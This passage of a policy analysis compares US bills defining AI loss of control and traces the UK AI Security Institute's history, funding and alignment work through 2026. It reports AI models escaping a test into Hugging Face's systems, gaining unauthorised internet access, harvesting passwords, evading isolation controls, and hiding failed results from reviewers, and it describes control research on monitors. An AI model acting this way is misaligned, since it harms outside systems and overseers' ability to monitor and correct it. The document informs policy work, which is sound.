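Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, a city's grid system would be out of control if garbled sensor readings made it cut off the wrong customers, because it would have behaved contrary to its programming. A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had set a limit of 200 would also qualify. The definition covers misalignment, since it includes pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown, but officials would have to find the important cases among many ordinary errors. Stix and colleagues worried that vague definitions would cause this problem.

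The Kill Switch definition is much narrower. It would exclude the case of the garbled readings, because the grid system would still be trying to supply everybody. The system that cut off a district to save money and then silenced the alarm would count, provided its maker was large enough. This is the closest to a definition of misalignment in any measure proposed or adopted in this period.

Lieu and Moran's bill gives four examples, including a model that subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism and one that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. The Senate bill has nearly the same phrase, with "safety constraints" in place of "safety restrictions", so whoever drafted the House bill had probably read it. If so, part of the House definition came from a bill that was almost a year old and whose sponsors had justified it largely on grounds other than security.

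The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading control" of its developer or user, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Its definition of interpretability includes people's ability to find the causes of "deceptive, or unintended" behaviour. These definitions are clearly meant to cover more than hacking, but a company that had to report a loss of control would have to decide for itself what counted as one.

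Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch bill. The Act still leaves loss of control undefined, but it adds another kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The sponsors probably borrowed this addition from California's frontier AI law of September 2025, which described the same kind of incident in almost the same words. Although the Act's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the addition probably owes more to this ordinary state law regulating companies than to the July incident or the security frame.

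### Would the Kill Switch bill have covered July?

If the Kill Switch bill had been law by the beginning of July, with its definitions unchanged, several requirements would have determined whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss-of-control scenario.

| Requirement | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power worth more than $100 million | OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
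| A system that the company offers to others | OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but never the research model | Unclear |
| At least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year | GPT-5.6 Sol was new in 2026, and the research model earned nothing | Unclear |
| Behaviour outside structured testing | The models began in a test and ended in another company's live systems | Unclear |
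| A goal that nobody intended | The models wanted to pass the test, but some adopted goals from other agents | Unclear |

The revenue requirement could exempt almost every new model. It refers to money from "such technology", which could mean one AI system or all of a company's large systems. If each system has to qualify separately, a model released in June would remain outside the law until at least the following January, however much it earned. If a company's models count together, OpenAI easily meets the requirement, although it is still doubtful whether the law covers a model that OpenAI keeps to itself. The Department of Homeland Security could settle both points when it updates the definitions.

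The exclusion for testing is harder to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but this breach began inside a test. OpenAI could argue that its models were working on the test throughout. The department could answer that the test ended when the models left OpenAI's network, because no one had designed it to include Hugging Face's servers.

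The bill's wording supports both sides. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies under that phrase. The exclusion is sensible because developers should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every success to the government. The bill could preserve that freedom and remove the ambiguity by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a model affects systems outside the test.

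The agents' earlier behaviour is easier to classify. OpenAI found that some of them had gained internet access without permission during training runs in May. Training is not testing on any normal reading, so that episode might count even if the July intrusion did not.

It is also unclear whether the models had an unintended goal. According to OpenAI's July account, they were trying to solve a hacking test, as the company had asked, but used methods that nobody had allowed. A lawyer could argue that the goal was intended and only the methods were not. The August account makes that harder to argue, because it says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and passwords that might help the group. The models also got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, which resembles the bill's example of altering safety restrictions. But the bill's examples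 may apply only when a model is already pursuing an unintended goal, in which case the resemblance does not settle whether the models had one.

The 15-day reporting deadline also depends on when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, which would give the company until 3 August to report, and it disclosed the incident publicly long before then. But an internal team had seen some of the unauthorised internet access in late May, though the leaders who later handled the response did not grasp what it meant. If a company becomes aware of an incident when any employee sees it, the deadline passed in June.

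An emergency order would have made little difference by then. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI began halting the test runs on 19 July. OpenAI could have stopped the models at any time but did not notice soon enough that it needed to. The bill requires a shutdown switch but does not directly require the monitoring needed to know when to use it.

The sponsors named two incidents as reasons for the bill, but the Anthropic case almost certainly falls outside its definition of a covered incident, and the other may too. A person who gets around Fable 5's safeguards to find security flaws is misusing the model, and the model need not have an unintended goal. Unless this led to deaths or damage on the scale the bill sets, there would be no covered incident, and the department could not order a shutdown.

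The vaguer texts might have worked better for the July incident. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition has no exception for tests, and the models plainly went beyond the scope their operators intended. Under the FRONTIER Act, most people would probably agree that OpenAI had lost control of its models, with or without a definition. But the Senate bill's ban covers only systems that a developer makes available to others, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from using the research model internally.

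### Security wording and public support

Legislators might respond to the national security framing because they expect voters to. Testing whether voters do would take an experiment that randomly told half the participants that a shutdown rule protects the country from a national security threat, and the other half that the same rule prevents accidents with unsafe AI. If support differed between the groups, the wording would be the likely reason, and researchers could check whether its effect differed between Republicans and Democrats.

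Lieu's press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll that found 86% support for a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The poll did not compare support with and without a security framing, so it cannot show whether that framing affected support. Support this high may encourage a nervous legislator, but it leaves little room for better wording to win over more voters. The security frame's advocates mostly want to persuade officials and members of Congress, and an experiment on voters would give only indirect evidence of what persuades them.

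### What became law and what did not

None of the bills on frontier models had become law by late November 2026. The Senate sent the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to its official record, and AGORA still listed it as proposed the following February. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

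The Kill Switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January, or he would have to reintroduce it. The bill's prospects in the House had improved, because Democrats were about to take control of the chamber and had elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth most senior post. It would still need the support of the Senate and the president.

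The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science, neither of which is a security committee. A company's duties would depend on its size. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts a developer in the top tier if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers in that tier would need independent organisations to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control.

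The main dispute over the bill is who should regulate AI companies. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws, but had not published the text by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The two parties broadly agree that companies should report a loss of control, but this dispute could still keep them from passing a law that requires it.

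The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 is another possible route, because Congress passes such a bill nearly every year. According to the *Congressional Record*, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed an amendment called "Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and AI Security Risks", which becomes part of the bill only if adopted. Adversaries come first in the title, and "AI security risks" could mean hacked models, misaligned ones or both.

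The executive branch has done more. The June order remains in force, and on 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not just AI that surpasses human intelligence. The accord's commitments are voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

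The July incident prompted more visible action in Congress than the security frame had. Within ten weeks it had led to the letters, Subramanyam's proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the "Rogue AI" hearing. Some of the activity in September may have been a response to warnings from Anthropic's staff at about the same time. The definitions of loss of control also predated the incident, and advocates of the security frame had helped to keep the subject in front of legislators. The incident gave legislators a reason to take up these existing ideas, but it has not yet been enough to get them passed into law.

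Before July, the executive branch acted on national security grounds because officials feared that people would use powerful models for hacking. The accord, which came after the incident, could cover more than the June order because auditors can examine how a company handles its own models as well as what those models could do for an attacker. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They will cover the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face if they require auditors to check whether models, including research systems that the public never sees, pursue goals their developers did not intend.

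## The British institute that changed safety to security and funded alignment

Britain's institute has lasted through two changes of prime minister, whereas most of the American measures come from an administration that is still in office, so it is too early to tell whether they will outlast it. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, moved it to another department. Loss of control was one of the institute's original subjects, and its leaders were warning the prime minister about it in November 2026.

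### Loss of control before the security label

Sunak's government built the institute out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team it had set up a few months earlier to evaluate the most capable models. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would explore "all the risks", social harms among them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) filled in the details in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which names four subjects for early evaluations:

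- dual-use capabilities, such as helping someone commit cybercrime or obtain a weapon
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people intervene

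The institute's tests for loss of control would have a purpose even if nobody ever attacked an AI system, so misalignment had entered its remit fifteen months before a minister put "security" in its name. But security was already part of the case for the institute. DSIT wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", and argued that only governments could test for some dangers because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

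DSIT also specified that the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or decide whether a company could release a model.

### What ministers said the new name meant

Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials.

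The press release and the speech gave rather different impressions. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all involve a person misusing AI. It also said the institute would get a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. It did not mention loss of control.

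In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed most of the same misuses but also said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) again defined the name by examples of misuse, then added on the second page that risks might come "from the models themselves".

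Although the institute still worked on AI getting out of control, its press release no longer described this as a focus. Anyone who had only the release could reasonably have concluded that misuse had replaced misalignment, as sceptics of the security frame would predict. Journalists at Fortune (2025) seem to have thought so, because they asked Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, why it no longer focused on AI getting out of control.

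Ministers openly dropped the subject of bias. The press release said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also quoted Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle maintained that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which DSIT planned to evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

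The critics mostly objected to this loss. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’". LBC quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, as saying it was "unclear if there's still a plan to meaningfully address" a whole range of harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI.

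Kyle wrote to the committee that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias. But a subject that leaves a well-protected institute may end up somewhere with less protection, and Burnham's government broke up DSIT seventeen months after the letter.

### What the scientists went on studying

The institute published a new research agenda on 6 May 2025. According to the trade association techUK (2025), its three priorities were the most pressing risks, better evaluations, and alignment and control. The risks included autonomous systems and cyber and criminal misuse. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted a growing emphasis on technical solutions. The institute's alignment team focused on AI systems that pursue a seriously harmful course of action by themselves, outside human control. This focus passes the fidelity check because it requires no attacker.

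| Subject | Plans in November 2023 | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks and weapons | One of four subjects | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Safeguards against misuse | One of four subjects | Kept |
| Loss of control | One of four subjects | Kept, with separate work on autonomy, control and alignment |
| Manipulation and wider effects on society | Part of "societal impacts" | Partly kept, as work on human influence and societal resilience |
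| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Dropped |

The institute also organised its technical staff in a way that protects work on misalignment. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it assigned misuse to a Safeguards Analysis team and loss of control to its Control and Alignment teams. It explained that misuse safeguards "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". For example, a filter that blocks a hacker's requests for malicious code does not stop a model from writing such code for its own purposes.

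Control researchers, in this technical sense, assume that a model may be misaligned and look for ways to prevent harm anyway. They might give the city's grid system a separate monitor, then have colleagues play the misaligned system and try to silence the alarm without the monitor detecting it. Alignment researchers would try to train a system that would not try to silence it. The institute thinks both are necessary, because control methods become unreliable once a model is too capable for human auditors to check.

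The new name changed what ministers emphasised much more than what the institute's scientists did, and their work on alignment and control continued into 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts. In May 2026 the institute published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in June its website still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

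### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment researchers outside the institute. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers announced "over £15 million" for the project. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, Amazon Web Services (AWS) would provide up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors would invest in companies that wanted to sell alignment products. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

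By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* credited OpenAI with £5.6 million of this and announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Divided among 60 projects, £27 million averages £450,000 each, enough to employ a small university team for a few years.

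Much of the money may not come from governments. The backers include British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, but also OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS, and charities and investors such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The two announcements give a figure for only one cash contribution, OpenAI's, which is about a fifth of the total. That leaves about £21.4 million, or about £16.4 million if the total includes £5 million of AWS credits, and some of the remainder came from other companies and charities.

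Private money made the fund's first round much larger than the launch announcement had promised, and it can continue when a chancellor is cutting budgets. But OpenAI is paying for research that might show its own models to be misaligned, and it could stop paying. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That independence is easier to defend because a public institute leads the fund.

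DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years. The fund's first round equals about 45% of the planned funding for one of those later years, but partners paid part of it, so the institute's own share was smaller. The whole round is still larger than the highest annual estimate for AI Forge, the Pentagon's comparable programme, which had listed no winners.

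The budget also shows that the word "security" can have brought the institute little more than stable funding by then. The £60 million was flat, so it bought less each year as prices rose, and DSIT said the money was for maintaining current operations, while the department's overall research budget was growing in real terms.

### What the grants were for, and the missing second round

The February announcement doesn't describe the projects it counts, but the fund's call for proposals shows what kinds of work the institute wanted. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the institute invited researchers to turn the difficulties of alignment into tasks that others could measure. One difficulty is scalable oversight, or judging an AI system's work when people lack the expertise, money or time to check it. A team might give students different kinds of help in grading a model's answers to problems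 that only professors can solve, then compare the students' grades with the professors' to see which kinds let the students catch mistakes.

A model may also be trying to deceive its examiners. Researchers could train a model to hide a goal, as the army's spare-parts agent hid one, and see whether teams who had not been told the goal could discover it.

The fund also wanted mathematical work. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist on its advisory board, supported attempts to produce "alignment protocols with provable guarantees". Such a guarantee would still help if a model could tell when it was being tested. The fund's organisers expected contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory, and none of this work requires an adversary or a military use.

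In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August the fund's website said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not explain the change. Burnham took office and reorganised the government in July, which might have caused the delay, but the institute may equally have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects.

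The delay matters because the Alignment Project is the clearest case of a security institution directing public money to research on misalignment. The institute has survived, but its main programme of grants for outside alignment research has had one round so far.

### Security, trust and growth in the same announcement

Ministers gave several reasons for the fund, though advocates of the security frame might claim it as a success. At the launch, Kyle said alignment was about "safeguarding our national security", and in the same statement he promised AI that was more trustworthy and better at delivering growth, public services and skilled jobs. The announcement added that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust.

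By February 2026, when the fund had nearly doubled, security had largely disappeared from the argument. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research tackled this barrier directly. The announcement called alignment crucial for the security of AI systems, but did not use the phrase "national security".

The institute had similarly mixed reasons for its smaller Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the £5 million fund would support national security, public confidence and wider adoption of AI.

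The announcements made all these arguments together, so nobody can tell from them which one persuaded the Treasury. Internal papers from the spending decision might show this, and a comparison with a similar programme that ministers justified on only one ground would also help. The 2023 plans show that a British government was willing to study loss of control and fund basic safety research at a body named for safety. The institute therefore did not need the security framing to take up misalignment, though the framing may have helped keep that work there when the new government was reviewing its predecessor's projects.

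The argument from trust also has a weakness, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it. The officers who used the spare-parts agent rated it highly because it hid the evidence against itself. A government that cared only about adoption would have no reason to look for such evidence until something went wrong.

### A new prime minister, a new department and more money

Burnham promoted Narayan to the cabinet on 20 July 2026. Narayan's more junior job under Starmer had already covered the institute, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). On 22 July, the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that DSIT's functions would go to other departments. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up DSIT would create uncertainty and "lead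 to a loss of focus".

The institute has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that ran it, and its staff still work on misalignment despite its change of name. It is the most durable of the cases here. But it has been through only one change of governing party, when Labour took power in July 2024, and it was still called the AI Safety Institute then. A safety institute can therefore survive an election, but we don't yet know whether the security name would help it survive another.

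After the move, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. This was a 50% increase on the £240 million that DSIT had planned for the four years to 2030. The Treasury listed the money under the heading "AI Security", together with £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes, and introduced the whole package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

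That description is mostly about misuse, and it assigns the institute's share to testing, research and technical standards without mentioning alignment. If the institute spends some of the money on its control and alignment teams, a budget that ministers justified by the risk of misuse will fund work on misalignment, as some advocates of the security frame hope. But a future minister could also redirect the money to hacking tests without breaking any promise.

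The institute's funding does not give it a right to examine companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Once governments treat advanced models as national security assets, even an ally may have to wait for access. A longer interruption would hurt work on misalignment as well as hacking, because evaluators need access to a model to test it for deception.

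In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. They also wanted better controls on the training, containment and internal use of models before release, which would cover a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Their argument was largely economic, because they thought people would not use AI widely unless they could trust it.

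### Burnham's line in the sand

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which he asked it to publish the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, as writing that nobody has found a way to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also said that people may become less able to monitor AI systems as those systems do more of the work of building AI.

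Their evidence included tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts the institute had it check. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI could outpace human control on its present course, but called themselves "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

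The letter also drew on hacking tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five. Over a year, tasks get nearly three times longer at the slower rate and more than five times longer at the faster one. Both a criminal and an agent that had escaped its developer could use that ability.

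Burnham took up the warning on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems," he said in a statement that accompanied his appearance, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, based on four guardrails:

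- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The first of these is directly about misalignment, and only the last is partly about misuse. The statement includes loss of control, which the press release announcing the institute's new name had left out.

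Burnham did this with little security language. His phrase "dangerous tipping point" has the urgency of a security warning, but the statement describes the goal as AI safety and never uses the words "national security". He asked for disclosure, incident reports and independent checks, which are ordinary regulation rather than exceptional measures.

Burnham used the language of attack and defence later in the statement, when he discussed a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The attack probably drew more attention to his other warning, but he treated the two problems separately. Improving the government's firewalls would not stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions.

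Burnham's guardrails are so far a negotiating position and do not bind any company. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December. These will show whether "AI does what we want" has become something an evaluator can test.

### The American institute's two new names

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the same time as the British one. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the British institute did, but did not replace it with "security".

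Security did shape the centre's work. The centre kept the job of testing frontier models with their developers' cooperation, but in the AI Action Plan the White House directed it towards misuse and foreign backdoors and left out loss of control. Staff still included misaligned agents in their request for public comments, and the centre is a partner in AI Forge. In Britain, by contrast, whole teams work on loss of control, and the institute's leaders have raised it with the prime minister.

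ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. The classified hacking tests of 2026 went to the National Security Agency. Both governments could present AI as a security issue, but the United States gave its AI testing centre much less money, even though it spends far more on defence than Britain.

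Their leaders also disagree about the remedy. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and posted in September that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham's compact would need the support of Trump's government, or a successor's, because most of the companies whose models the British institute tests are American.
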